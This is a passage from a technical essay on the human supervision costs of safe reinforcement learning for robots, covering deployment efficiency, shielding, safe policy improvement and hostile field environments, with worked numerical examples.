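Suppose people at the dock have watched and tested a policy, and engineers have built a blocker and a simulator from its data. When the engineers retrain on the latest batch, they get a different controller, and part of that work no longer applies to it.

### What expires, and what lasts

When the policy changes, the evidence that it is safe is the first thing to go out of date. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a fall show with 95% confidence that the tested policy falls in fewer than 1% of runs. Suppose that in any situation the new policy differs from the old one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Over a run of 300 steps, the chance that they differ at least once can reach about 3%. The old test didn't cover those runs, so a change too small to notice in a single decision raises the upper bound on the fall rate from 1% to 4%.

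A dataset that covers one policy may not cover the next, because coverage depends on where the policy goes. If 1% of the recordings come from beside the parked trucks and the new policy spends 20% of its time there, the coverage ratio is at least 20. Once the new policy has collected a batch as large as the old dataset, the ratio for that area drops to about 2. But this batch improves coverage for the policy that has just run, and the next policy may spend more time in a different part of the dock.

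A blocker does not always stay accurate. The Pong blocker also worked for new learners, but the blocker in the grid world with water made no errors in testing and then missed dangers during training.

A new policy can also make the supervisor's expectations wrong. After a week of watching a robot brake three metres from the edge, a supervisor knows that reaching two metres without braking is a bad sign. If the next policy normally brakes at two metres, the supervisor will either stop it needlessly or learn to wait longer, which is dangerous if the policy after that brakes late by mistake.

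Knowledge of the dock itself stays valid longer. A loaded robot needs the same distance to stop whichever policy sends the command, and a barrier holds any robot. Recordings stay useful for the same reason, as long as the environment doesn't change. If parts of it do, a learner has to decide which records to keep. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) describes a method that reuses past observations for the unchanged parts and limits the influence of outdated ones.

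### A cost in two parts

A simple formula separates the cost of changing policies from the cost of watching them:

total cost = M × V + n × t.

M is the number of policies that collect data, V is the time it takes to validate each one, n is the number of samples a person watches, and t is the time per sample.

Suppose validation takes two hours per policy and the person watches a million transitions (recorded steps) at 0.8 seconds each, the Pong supervisors' pace. Watching takes 222 hours no matter how many policies produced the data. Validation adds 20 hours for 10 policies, for a total of 242 hours, and 400 hours for 200 policies, for a total of 622.

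With these figures, validating one policy takes as long as watching 9,000 transitions, so a method that avoids one policy change saves time if it needs fewer than 9,000 extra transitions.

Two hours is a short test. In the earlier example, it took 67 hours of checking to show that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 frames. If each policy needs that much checking, 10 policies take 670 hours, three times as long as the watching, and 200 policies take more than 13,000 hours.

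The formula counts some work twice if the test runs also become training data. In Ankile and colleagues' system, a critic learns from runs the team collects anyway, including failures, and ranks the actions the policy proposes. This brought further gains in later rounds. The formula also leaves out the harm from any violations, which a team would have to count separately.

### Learning with five to ten policies

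Researchers usually compare algorithms by the number of samples they need. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) proposed also counting how many times the data-collecting policy changes before the algorithm has learned the task, a measure they call *deployment efficiency*. An algorithm that collects B transitions with each of I policies uses I × B samples and I deployments. Matsushima and colleagues argue that each policy needs validation before deployment because safety methods often provide no guarantee in practice when combined with neural networks.

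Their algorithm, BREMEN, works in rounds:

1. The current policy collects a batch of 100,000 or 200,000 transitions. The first policy is random.
2. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state from all the data so far.
3. Another network learns to imitate the policy that collected the latest batch.
4. The new policy starts as this imitation, with random variation added to its actions.
5. It practises on imagined runs, in which a randomly chosen prediction network supplies each next state. A limit on every update prevents large changes.
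6. The new policy replaces the old one and collects the next batch.

Starting a policy from an imitation guards against distribution shift. In the experiments, policies that started this way stayed closer to the last deployed policy than policies constrained by an explicit penalty did.

The paper also proves a bound for an idealised version, but the bound provides little protection. If the imitation is perfect and δ is the limit on each update, the old and new policies differ by at most T√(δ/2) after T updates, on a scale where 1 means completely different. With δ at 0.02, the bound reaches 1 after ten updates and no longer rules anything out.

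BREMEN learned to control four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant, with 5 to 10 deployments. Five batches of 200,000 and ten batches of 100,000 both come to a million transitions. ME-TRPO, an earlier algorithm that also learns a model of the environment, normally uses 100 to 300 deployments. SAC, a popular online algorithm, uses hundreds of thousands because it updates the policy after every transition. (The paper gives 100,000 to 500,000 for its own comparison and up to a million elsewhere.)

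However, SAC needed substantially fewer samples than BREMEN and sometimes reached better final performance. It made little progress when Matsushima and colleagues restricted it to BREMEN's few deployments, as did two offline algorithms that they ran repeatedly on new batches.

The number of policies is a poor measure of cost for an algorithm like SAC. At two hours per policy, 500,000 policies would take over a century to validate, but consecutive versions are almost identical, so a person would watch the robot continuously, as in HIL-SERL, rather than test each one. However, thousands of small updates may produce a very different policy, and nobody will have tested any version of it. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) makes a similar choice by alternating offline training with full online phases, without trying to minimise deployments.

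BREMEN can also learn from small batches, at least on some tasks. On a simulated cheetah, it used 50,000 recorded steps from behavior that scored 4,138 on average to train a policy that scored 5,823, while one of the offline algorithms reached 1,319. On the ant, its advantage over plain imitation was well within the variation between runs.

These results all come from simulations with no safety requirement. On a real dock, the worst part would be the beginning, when BREMEN's random policy has to act for at least 100,000 steps. A team would have to start from demonstrations or a trusted controller instead.

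### Why a few policies may not be enough

In a simple example, an agent must open 30 locked doors in a row. Each door has ten buttons, one of which opens it, and pressing a wrong button ends the run. A policy that varies its choices can use a batch of a million runs to try all 10⁶ combinations for the first six doors, and one of those runs opens all six. The next policy can then repeat that combination and use its batch on the following six doors. Opening all 30 doors this way takes five policies.

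A larger batch helps little. A hundred million runs cover eight doors instead of six, so the number of policies needed falls only from five to four. Trying every combination with a single policy would take a batch of 10³⁰ runs.

A deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, needs many more deployments. It presses the same buttons in all million runs of a batch, so each batch tests only one new button. With up to nine wrong buttons at each door, finding the right ones could take about 270 policies.

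Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved general versions of these limits. They assume a *linear* Markov decision process, in which d known features describe each state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. Each run lasts H steps. Every deployment can collect up to N runs, where N is fixed in advance and may grow only polynomially with d, H and the required accuracy. In the worst case, the number of deployments must then grow at least in proportion to

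- dH, if each deployed policy is deterministic
- H / log_d(NH), if a policy can vary its behaviour in any way.

So the number can't in general stay constant as tasks get longer. The batch size N appears only inside a logarithm, which is why larger batches helped little with the doors.

Real tasks can have a similar structure. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment in several stages, where patients may drop out if an early stage doesn't work. Doctors then have too few patients to learn what works in the later stages. In the video game Breakout, the player can't practise on a nearly empty wall before learning to knock out most of the bricks.

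Their algorithms explore the task layer by layer, one layer for each of its H steps. They collect enough data about the first step, use it to find policies that reach varied situations at the second, and repeat this through the last step. With deterministic policies, each layer takes a number of deployments proportional to d. If the deployed policy can be a mixture that picks one of many behaviours at the start of each run, one deployment per layer is enough.

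These are worst-case limits, and they don't apply to every task. Huang and colleagues note that the number can fall if the starting positions cover most of the possible states, or if the policy can reach every state within a few steps. A team can sometimes arrange this by starting the robot halfway through the task, but doing so beside an open edge is unsafe.

The limits also concern only the number of policies, not the number of accidents. In the door example, all but one of the million runs in the first batch end at a wrong button before reaching the seventh door. If each wrong button caused a fall, that batch alone would cause at least 999,999 falls, a far more serious problem than the number of deployments.

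### The batches the guarantees require

With fewer deployments, each batch must also be larger to guarantee a good result. Huang and colleagues' algorithm for deterministic policies has a setting that controls this tradeoff. Here ε is how far the final policy's reward may fall short of the best possible. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Deployments | Sufficient runs per deployment, roughly | With d = 10, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
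|---|---|---|
| 2dH + 1 | H⁹d⁶/ε⁴ | 201 deployments of 10¹⁹ runs |
| 6dH + 1 | H⁵d³·⁶/ε²·⁴ | 601 deployments of 10¹¹ runs |

Tripling the number of deployments reduces the size of each batch by a factor of 100 million, but even 10¹¹ runs are far more than any robot could do. The proof shows that these amounts are sufficient, but a real system might need far fewer runs. Huang and colleagues also say it is unknown whether the trade-off is exact.

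Better algorithms exist for mixtures of behaviours. The one in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) needs H deployments and roughly d²H⁵/ε² runs in total, which comes to ten deployments and 10⁹ runs with the same values. It assumes that some policy can explore every direction in the feature space at each step. The data then work for any reward function, so the team could change the robot's task without collecting more.

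However, a supervisor might dispute the count of ten policies. In the theory, a mixture counts as one deployment even if it contains hundreds of different behaviours, any of which could send the vehicle off the dock. If the team has to validate each behaviour separately, replacing many deterministic policies with one mixture may save little or no validation time.

### Exploring while keeping most of the reward

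Online businesses often add some randomness to their *production policy* to widen coverage without losing much revenue. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that this usually wastes some of the permitted exploration.

One safety requirement for single-step decisions, such as which web page to show a visitor, is that the policy collecting the data earns at least a fraction α of the production policy's expected reward, whatever the rewards of the individual actions are. Since any one action might provide all the reward, the data-collecting policy must choose each action with at least α times its probability under the production policy.

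Suppose the production policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and α is 0.8. The required minimums are 8%, 24% and 48%, which leaves 20% to distribute. Zhu and Kveton's *water-filling* method gives it to the least likely actions first. It raises the first action from 8% to 24%, then raises the first two together to 26%:

| Method | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
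| Production policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Mixing with random choice | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

To get an average of 1,000 examples of the least common action, the company needs about 4,900 decisions with mixing and 3,800 with water-filling.

In an online version of the method, SafePE, the number of policy updates grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. For example, if each batch is twice as long as the one before, a million decisions need about 20 updates and two million need one more.

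Near the edge of the dock, someone would first have to remove the disastrous actions, because water-filling gives every available action some probability.

Huang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for longer tasks. A cautious policy controls most runs from start to finish, and an exploratory policy controls a fraction α of them. Average performance drops at most in proportion to α, but the team needs 1/α times as many runs for the same amount of exploratory data. With α at 5%, collecting 1,000 exploratory runs takes 20,000 runs in total. If the team already trusts the cautious policy, the supervisor could concentrate on the 1,000 exploratory runs.

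A limit on average losses can also lengthen validation. In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) study how to collect data for evaluating a new policy while keeping the total result close to that of a trusted policy. Their algorithm tracks how much of the permitted loss remains and returns to the trusted policy when none is left. For example, suppose the trusted policy scores 10 per run, the test runs score 5, and the average has to stay at or above 9. At most one run in five can then be a test, so 50 test runs require 250 runs in total. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that in some problems no algorithm can collect the data efficiently within the limit, even one given the variability of the rewards in advance.

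### Changing a trusted policy only where there is data

*Safe policy improvement* starts from a trusted baseline and looks for a policy that, with high probability, is at most slightly worse than the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes a well-known version, SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those above the threshold.

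Suppose that at one spot on the dock the baseline turns left 60% of the time, drives straight 39% and turns right 1%. In 500 recorded visits, it turned right five times. Because five is below the threshold of seven, the new policy also turns right 1% of the time, whatever the estimated value of doing so. If driving straight has a higher estimated value than turning left, the new policy drives straight the other 99% of the time.

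Under SPIBB, the new policy will turn right as often as the baseline did, even if turning right leads over the edge. SPIBB therefore depends on the baseline being safe, and its guarantee covers reward but not safety violations.

Galesloot and colleagues add a *shield*, a rule that removes actions with too high a risk before the policy is trained. Building the shield takes three steps:

1. For each action in each state, the algorithm calculates a range for the probability of every possible next state. More recordings make the range narrower.
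2. It finds the worst probabilities within these ranges and calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first.
3. It keeps the action if the worst-case chance of failure is below a threshold θ.

The shield also applies to the baseline, so "right" can now drop from 1% to 0%. The data don't need to contain any falls, because people specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. For example, they have to specify that driving forward at the edge can lead to a fall.

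Unlike a test of one policy, a shield describes the environment, so it can apply to any new policy that uses only the permitted actions. This could greatly reduce the work of validating each new policy. With high probability, every action the shield allows has a risk below θ, provided the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards.

A reward-seeking policy may not act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of a fall and otherwise returns the robot to a place where it can choose a completely safe route. With θ at 20%, the shield allows the shortcut every time. A robot that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of falling. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

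Strict thresholds also require a lot of data. Suppose the algorithm spreads a 10% chance of error over 100 possible transitions. If the robot has taken an action 100 times in a given state without falling, the formula for the ranges still allows a fall probability of about 20%. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes about 38,000 recordings of the same action in the same state. With no recorded falls, an exact calculation would need only about 700. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter ranges are possible.

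They tested the method on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. With small datasets, shielded policies generally did better than unshielded ones, and the gains were largest in the worst runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded results were better than the average unshielded result at every dataset size. The difference mostly disappeared with enough data. On a grid with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

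These results do not show that the policies are safe enough for a real dock. The threshold was 20% in three of the problems and 1% in the maze. In states where no action met the threshold, the algorithm used the actions that came closest, which is sensible but falls outside the guarantee. The researchers also judged safety mainly from the average reward. A negative average shows that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy can do so and still have a positive average.

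A shield built from a fixed dataset can also prevent the robot from collecting the data needed to show that a forbidden action is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive, but the learner must then also try actions the shield forbids, which makes collection somewhat less safe.

### Getting more from each batch

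A team can also reduce the number of rounds by making each batch more varied. Najib and colleagues deploy several policies per round and train them to behave differently from one another. They train one policy only for reward and safety and use it to measure progress. The others also get a bonus for variety.

The bonus depends on the smallest distance between any two policies' predicted runs. If it used the average distance, one unusual policy could raise the bonus for the whole group. For example, three policies with pairwise distances of 1, 9 and 9 have an average distance of 6.3, even though two of them are nearly identical.

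Najib and colleagues describe three ways to keep the policies safe. The first subtracts a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, which they consider counter-intuitive where safety is critical. The second applies a large penalty only to actions that are not reasonably likely under the recorded behaviour. The third lets the policy choose only actions that it calculates will keep measurements such as speed within limits set by experts. This works only if an action's effect on those measurements is known and linear.

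On a simulator of industrial control problems, using varied policies in each round sped up improvement between rounds, but less so when the policies had to stay close to recorded behaviour. In the cost formula, variety can reduce the number of rounds but increases the number of policies in each. If each policy takes two hours to validate, ten rounds of five policies take 100 hours, so the method saves validation time only if it replaces more than 50 single-policy rounds.

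Choosing better starting positions avoids this problem. Ankile and colleagues chose theirs from failures in earlier rounds. For the same number of supervised runs, their policies improved faster than with evenly spread starts. This can reduce the number of policies and the time spent watching.

### Fewer changes mean later corrections

A frozen policy repeats its mistakes until the batch ends. At ten steps a second, a batch of 200,000 transitions lasts about five and a half hours. If a flaw in the policy causes a dangerous action once every 10,000 steps, the supervisor has to catch it about 20 times. Halving the batch size would reduce that to about 10, but would require validating twice as many policies.

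Qiao and Wang show that an algorithm can't both minimize the total reward lost during learning and be deployment-efficient. For example, if a million runs are divided into ten equal batches, a policy that knows nothing about the task controls the first 100,000. With the best online algorithms, the reward lost grows only with the square root of the number of runs, which is 1,000 here. Limiting the first batch to 1,000 runs would take about 1,000 deployments if the batches are equal.

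Batches that start small and grow avoid much of this loss. They also suit human supervision, because a new policy gets a short trial before anyone relies on it for a long batch. But Huang and colleagues point out that very short batches can be impractical when preparing a new policy takes a long time.

A team can also end a batch early and return to the previous policy. This needs little new validation if the dock hasn't changed, and the recordings so far are still useful. But if a single violation would be catastrophic, short batches and a quick return to the old policy aren't enough, because the first fall may happen before the batch ends or the team switches back.

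## Hostile environments where the task itself is hard

On a shipwreck in a current or a hillside after rain, a policy may fail most of its attempts and endanger the robot in many of them. A loading dock is fairly easy for a robot, with a flat floor and an edge that doesn't move, and most deliveries there succeed.

A *hostile environment* is one where dangers are frequent, recovery is difficult, or conditions or opponents change to the controller's disadvantage. The task may also be so hard that success is rare. These four difficulties often occur together, but they affect the cost of supervision differently, and frequent danger makes part of the work cheaper.

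### Frequent danger

According to the labour formula, a supervisor collects enough examples to train a blocker much sooner when they see dangers often. But they also have to intervene more often, and each danger they miss can do harm.

People miss a smaller share of dangers when dangers are common, but they still miss more in total. The drivers who watched dashboard clips missed 40% of rare hazards and 18% of common ones. At those rates, a supervisor would miss about 4 dangers in 1,000 attempts if 1% of the attempts were dangerous, and about 55 if 30% were.

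### Failure that nobody can undo

If a failure is irreversible, the supervisor has to act before the robot reaches a point of no return, which may be long before the accident. For example, an underwater vehicle with a top speed of 1 metre per second might drift towards a pump intake. Once the water around it flows towards the intake faster than that, the vehicle can't escape, even if it is still several metres away and undamaged.

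Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use recordings to estimate where such points lie. They look for the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which a controller can avoid violations indefinitely. They start with every state that is not itself a violation, remove each state from which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, and repeat with the smaller set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which a controller can stay safe for at least k more steps.

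When the calculation uses recordings instead of a known model, it can keep a dangerous state or remove a safe one by mistake. A later round can still remove the dangerous state, but the safe state never returns, and the states that lead to it may then look unsafe too. Wang and Zhang therefore keep any state from which a recorded run continued safely for the required number of steps. Near the pump intake, these would be recordings of narrow escapes, which are the most dangerous ones to collect.

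A long delay between the point of no return and the accident also makes the danger harder for a risk critic to detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that a threshold of γᴴ, where γ is the critic's discount, keeps the robot out of dead ends if the environment has no randomness, the critic is accurate, and every dead end leads to a violation within H steps. With a discount of 0.8, the threshold is 0.33 for a delay of 5 steps and about 0.000014 for a delay of 50 steps. A learned critic is unlikely to be precise enough for the smaller threshold.

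### Conditions that change, and opponents who change them

A change in the environment can turn good demonstrations into bad examples. In *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026), a human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of a ground vehicle passing an obstacle, 12 on each side. In a later training task, the researchers blocked one route, so half the demonstrations led towards the blockage.

Conditions can also lower the success rate on the same task. Perez-Haiek, Macesanu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied at Sea*, tested an underwater vehicle at a shipwreck and a marina in Malta. It grasped a small rod in 42.4% of attempts by day and 26.2% at night. At these rates, collecting 200 successful grasps would take about 470 attempts by day and 760 at night. The success rate for mooring to a ladder fell from 63.9% by day to 49.5% at night.

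A clean safety record is also weaker evidence about any one condition when the runs cover several. If a robot completes 300 runs without a fall, but only 30 of them on a wet floor, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the fall rate of 1% per run for that mix of conditions and 10% for wet floors alone.

An opponent can choose the worst conditions. Someone who wants the robot to fall can wet the floor before every run, and then only the 10% bound is relevant. The opponent can also look for situations that the blocker fails to recognise, and might find one faster than the Road Runner learner did. After the engineers fix that one, the opponent could switch to another. The supervisor therefore can't rely on past runs to predict the next danger, and the engineers have to keep testing for as long as the opponent keeps trying.

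### Rare success

If a policy succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. This is 1.25 attempts at a success rate of 80% and 20 attempts at 5%, and the supervisor has to watch all of them. If the supervisor takes over to complete a failing attempt, the recording ends in success but doesn't show that the policy can do the task.

Low success rates are common in hard environments. In *AQUAACT*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on underwater tasks such as following a diver or scanning a wreck. None succeeded in more than a fifth of its 50 attempts, even in a simulator.

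### A benign project and a hostile one

The following comparison uses invented inputs for illustration. Suppose a team needs 200 successful attempts from each policy before training the next one, and each attempt takes two minutes, including resetting the scene. A supervisor watches every attempt and intervenes once in each dangerous one.

| | Benign | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 5% |
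| Dangerous attempts | 1% | 30% |
| Policies | 5 | 20 |
| Attempts per policy | 250 | 4,000 |
| Total attempts | 1,250 | 80,000 |
| Interventions | about 12 | 24,000 |
| Hours of supervision | 42 | 2,667 |

One person working 40 hours a week would need about a week to supervise the benign project and 15 months to supervise the hostile one. The hostile project takes 64 times as long because its lower success rate multiplies the hours by 16 and its larger number of policies multiplies them by 4. Its higher danger rate doesn't add hours, since an attempt takes two minutes either way, but it makes interventions 30 times as frequent. The hostile project therefore needs 1,920 times as many interventions in total. The supervisor has to step in about every seven minutes, compared with every three hours and twenty minutes in the benign project.

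The hostile project does produce examples for training a blocker faster. If the blocker needs 120 dangerous examples, as in Pong, and each dangerous attempt provides one, collecting them takes 13 hours in the hostile project. In the benign project it would take 400 hours, almost ten times the project's length.

The team could then let the blocker replace the supervisor for most of the remaining 2,654 hours. But a blocker that caught 99% of the dangers would still miss more than 200 of them in that time. This might be acceptable if a miss meant a scratched hull, but not if it meant losing the vehicle.

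The comparison probably overstates the total for the hostile environment, because it assumes the policies never improve. If the last ten policies succeeded half the time, the total would fall from 80,000 attempts to 44,000, or 1,467 hours. A team might also reuse successes from earlier policies. But the comparison leaves out the separate work of validating each new policy.

### How failure can bring a robot to a halt

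The comparison depends on the robot continuing to attempt the task. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* that a cautious learner can stop moving if it starts with too few demonstrations.

The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks. In SimplePointBot, the agent steers around a block to reach a goal. In Bottleneck, it passes through a pipe between two chambers without touching the walls. SimpleVelocityBot also has a block, but the agent controls its acceleration instead of its velocity and can't observe its velocity. The agent loses one point for every step it spends away from the goal, so the reward doesn't indicate which direction to go.

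The learner starts with recordings of runs that reach the goal and runs that deliberately violate the constraint. It uses these to train networks that predict movement, future reward, violations and whether a state is part of the goal. Another network estimates the *safe set*, which usually means the states from which the controller is believed able to continue without a violation. In this method, a state belongs to the safe set if it lies on a successful run or leads to a state that does.

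Before each action, the agent plans five steps ahead. It looks for a sequence of actions that keeps the estimated probability of a violation at or below 20% at every step and has at least a 20% chance of ending in the safe set. After each run, it adds the new data to the old and updates the networks.

With too few demonstrations, the agent often misses the goal. Its failed runs pass through the same early states as the demonstrations, so the network trains on more and more examples in which those states did not lead to success. For example, if 25 successful demonstrations and 100 failed runs all cross the starting area, only 20% of the runs through it succeed. With 125 successful demonstrations and the same 100 failed runs, the share would be 56%.

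The safe set then shrinks, leaving the agent fewer places to go and making it even less likely to reach the goal. After 50 updates in SimplePointBot, the safe set was practically empty. The agent predicted that every movement would be unsafe, so it stayed where it was.

Avoiding this took 125 demonstrations on SimplePointBot and 50 on Bottleneck. On SimpleVelocityBot, the agent never learned to reach the goal reliably, however many demonstrations it was given.

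A robot that has stopped moving causes no violations and needs no interventions, so it would look excellent if judged only by its safety record. But someone would still have to watch it, and the recordings would contain almost no useful data.

### Forgetting the failures

The remedy that Quessy and colleagues propose is *optimistic forgetting*. The learner checks its average return over the last 25 runs, on a normalised scale. If the return is below 0.5, it deletes those runs from its dataset. The original demonstrations then keep more of their influence, and the safe set stays open towards the goal. (The printed algorithm joins the two conditions with "or", so it would also delete data every 25 runs after good results. The description in the text makes more sense.)

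With this change, SimplePointBot needed 25 demonstrations instead of 125, and SimpleVelocityBot learned to reach the goal with 125. The method still needs some successful demonstrations to start with, because its optimism has to be based on existing successes.

If a demonstration takes two minutes, needing 100 fewer of them saves 200 minutes of human work. Deleting a batch of 25 supervised runs of the same length wastes 50 minutes, so deleting four such batches would cancel out the saving.

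The more serious problem is that the rule deletes runs based on their return, regardless of what they contain. A robot that slides on an oily patch for the first time probably gets a low return, but the recording of that slide is the data its violation estimator should be trained on. In the illustrative hostile project, seven or eight of 25 runs would be dangerous. The networks train on a run before the rule deletes it, but they keep training without it afterward and could forget the danger, as the HIRL learners did.

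With a success rate of 5%, the rule might also delete nearly all the data. If a normalised return of 0.5 roughly corresponds to succeeding half the time, almost every group of 25 runs would fail the test and be deleted, along with about one successful run per group.

Quessy and colleagues report returns but no violation counts, and they did not test whether the deletions remove useful information about danger. Their results are good evidence that the rule keeps a simulated agent moving, but not that it keeps the agent safe. A more careful rule might remove failed runs only from the data for the safe set and keep them for the violation estimator. This would preserve the record of the oily patch without teaching the robot to give up on the whole route.

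### Generating the demonstrations automatically

Quessy and colleagues also tried to produce the initial recordings without human demonstrations or a hand-written controller. They trained an agent to learn four distinct behaviours, called *skills*. The agent was rewarded for visiting new states, making its skills easy to tell apart, and matching a target based on the distance to the goal. Without an added penalty for violations and a bonus for reaching the goal, it tended to get stuck on the block.

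After four million steps of training, the researchers checked which skills reached the goal and recorded 100 goal-reaching runs. For the other half of the dataset, they started the agent at random positions and kept 100 runs that ended in a violation.

They compared this dataset with two others of the same size, one collected entirely with hand-written controllers and one that combined violations from a controller with goal-reaching runs from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent learned fastest from the controller-only dataset. With either of the other datasets, it took longer to learn to reach the goal reliably, probably because the recorded runs reached the goal but had trouble stopping there.

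Starting with the fully automatic data did give the agent one benefit, a larger safe set after 50 further runs. Quessy and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the recordings. They argue that it also makes exploration safer, but they again give no violation counts.

The comparison used only SimplePointBot, the simplest task, and gave the agent its exact position instead of images. On SimpleVelocityBot, the skill-learning method did not produce useful goal-reaching behaviour in a reasonable time. Using 16 or 64 skills was also too slow.

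"Unsupervised" in this method means that nobody designs the demonstrations, not that the robot can safely train alone. At ten steps a second, four million steps would take a real robot 111 hours, and nothing would prevent collisions during that time. The method replaces the work of writing a controller with a much longer period of dangerous practice, so it makes sense only in a simulator or where collisions do no harm.

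### When no policy can meet the requirements

Sometimes the robot fails because the task is impossible under the given requirements. Suppose a delivery robot has to cover 40 metres in 20 seconds, which requires an average speed of 2 metres per second. On a wet floor it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, and its sensors detect an obstacle from 3 metres away. To stop in time, it can't go faster than

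√(2 × 0.5 × 3) ≈ 1.7 metres per second.

The trip takes at least 23 seconds, even without counting the time needed to react and accelerate, so no policy can meet both the deadline and the safety limit.

More supervision can't change this. A supervisor can stop the robot before each collision, and the engineers can train on the recordings, but every new policy has the same brakes and sensors. The team has to change one of three things:

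- the performance target, for example by allowing 24 seconds
- the safety limit, for example by accepting light contact with a soft bumper
- the equipment, for example by fitting brakes that are twice as strong, which raises the safe speed to 2.4 metres per second.

A person could also stay with the robot permanently and handle the cases it can't. The team would then be evaluating the robot and the person together, and would have to pay for supervision for as long as the robot operates. The supervisor still wouldn't help with the delivery deadline, because the robot's stopping distance would be the same with a person driving it.

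Some offline methods already change their objective where safety is no longer possible. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls dead ends *infeasible* states and all others *feasible*. Its method trains the policy to increase the reward in feasible states, and to ignore the reward and reduce the violation in infeasible ones. For example, a robot that can't avoid a wall should hit it slowly. This is sensible if the violation is only a bump, but if any violation would be catastrophic, the robot should never start from an infeasible state.

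It is often hard to tell whether a task is impossible or the algorithm just hasn't solved it yet. Twenty failed policies are weak evidence that a task is impossible, because they may all have learned from the same poor data. The feasibility estimate that Keswani and colleagues use depends on the recorded actions, so a state can look infeasible just because nobody recorded a way out of it. Wang and Zhang's estimate has a similar limitation.

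A calculation like the one for the brakes is much stronger evidence, if its numbers are right. It also takes only a few minutes, so a team should do it before committing to 2,667 hours of supervision. If the team can't do such a calculation, it can ask an expert to do the task by remote control. An expert's success shows that the task is possible with that equipment in those conditions. Failure is less conclusive, because a machine may react faster than a person.

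### What field projects report

No one seems to have published the total hours of supervision or number of interventions needed to train a policy through its own attempts in a hostile real environment. Most field projects train on human demonstrations or in simulation instead, so their figures don't cover this kind of training.

Collecting data underwater can be slow. Wu and colleagues spent six days at Blue Grotto, a freshwater diving site in Florida, where experienced pilots steered a vehicle with a joystick. After cleaning, the recordings contained 2.0 hours of usable demonstrations in 53 episodes. Another 2.0 hours, from calibration, free driving and cave exploration, had no usable action labels.

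The team averaged 20 usable minutes per field day. At that rate, the 2,667 hours of the illustrative hostile project would take about 8,000 days in the field. The comparison is rough, because the team wanted good demonstrations and did not try to maximise running time. But it suggests that the supervisor's hours at the controls may be a small part of the cost at a remote site, since the team also has to travel, prepare the vehicle and retrieve it.

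Wu and colleagues had pilots record another 17.9 hours in a simulator that runs the vehicle's real control software. A policy trained first on the simulated data needed fewer real demonstrations to learn to scan a submerged deck.

Perez-Haiek and colleagues collected 748 demonstrations by remote control, 669 of them at the shipwreck and the marina. They then ran 508 graded tests, in which their better policy succeeded 47.9% of the time. They don't report how many hours people spent supervising or how often anyone had to step in.

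A swimming pool allows much more autonomy. *UMI-Underwater* (Li, Chung et al., 2026) used a scripted controller that found an object, approached it, closed the gripper and checked its hold by dragging the object for three seconds. It made 536 attempts in about 15 hours, and the team trained on 233 successful ones, or about one usable success every four minutes, compared with 40 minutes in the hostile project and 2.5 in the benign one. People scattered the objects again about every five hours and otherwise stepped in only when the vehicle got stuck or its cable tangled, though the paper doesn't report how often this happened. The controller also relied on four cameras at the corners of the pool to avoid collisions, which would be hard to set up around a wreck.

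Off-road researchers do count interventions, but usually while testing a finished system. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) drove an all-terrain vehicle over five courses totalling more than 1,500 metres. Their method, which predicts good long-range directions from camera images, needed fewer interventions than the methods they compared it with. The operator intervened if the vehicle was about to enter terrain that could destroy it, or if it could no longer reach the goal without turning back. A single count therefore combines dangerous errors with wrong turns that would have wasted only a few minutes.

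*Verti-WM* (2026) describes training on 70 minutes of physical off-road driving and 10.4 hours of simulated driving. *TADPO* (2026) trains its policy entirely in simulation before running it on a full-sized off-road vehicle.

Space projects have even less time for real trials. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. They tested it in two other simulators and on a low-friction table on the ground. They had about seven minutes for testing on the station, enough for eight manoeuvres.

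One of these, a docking attempt, failed. The robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so its software switched from the learned policy to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded while the communication signal was lost. Nobody on the ground could have stopped the robot at that point, so its safety depended on the automatic fallback.

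## Supervising the training of language-model agents that use tools

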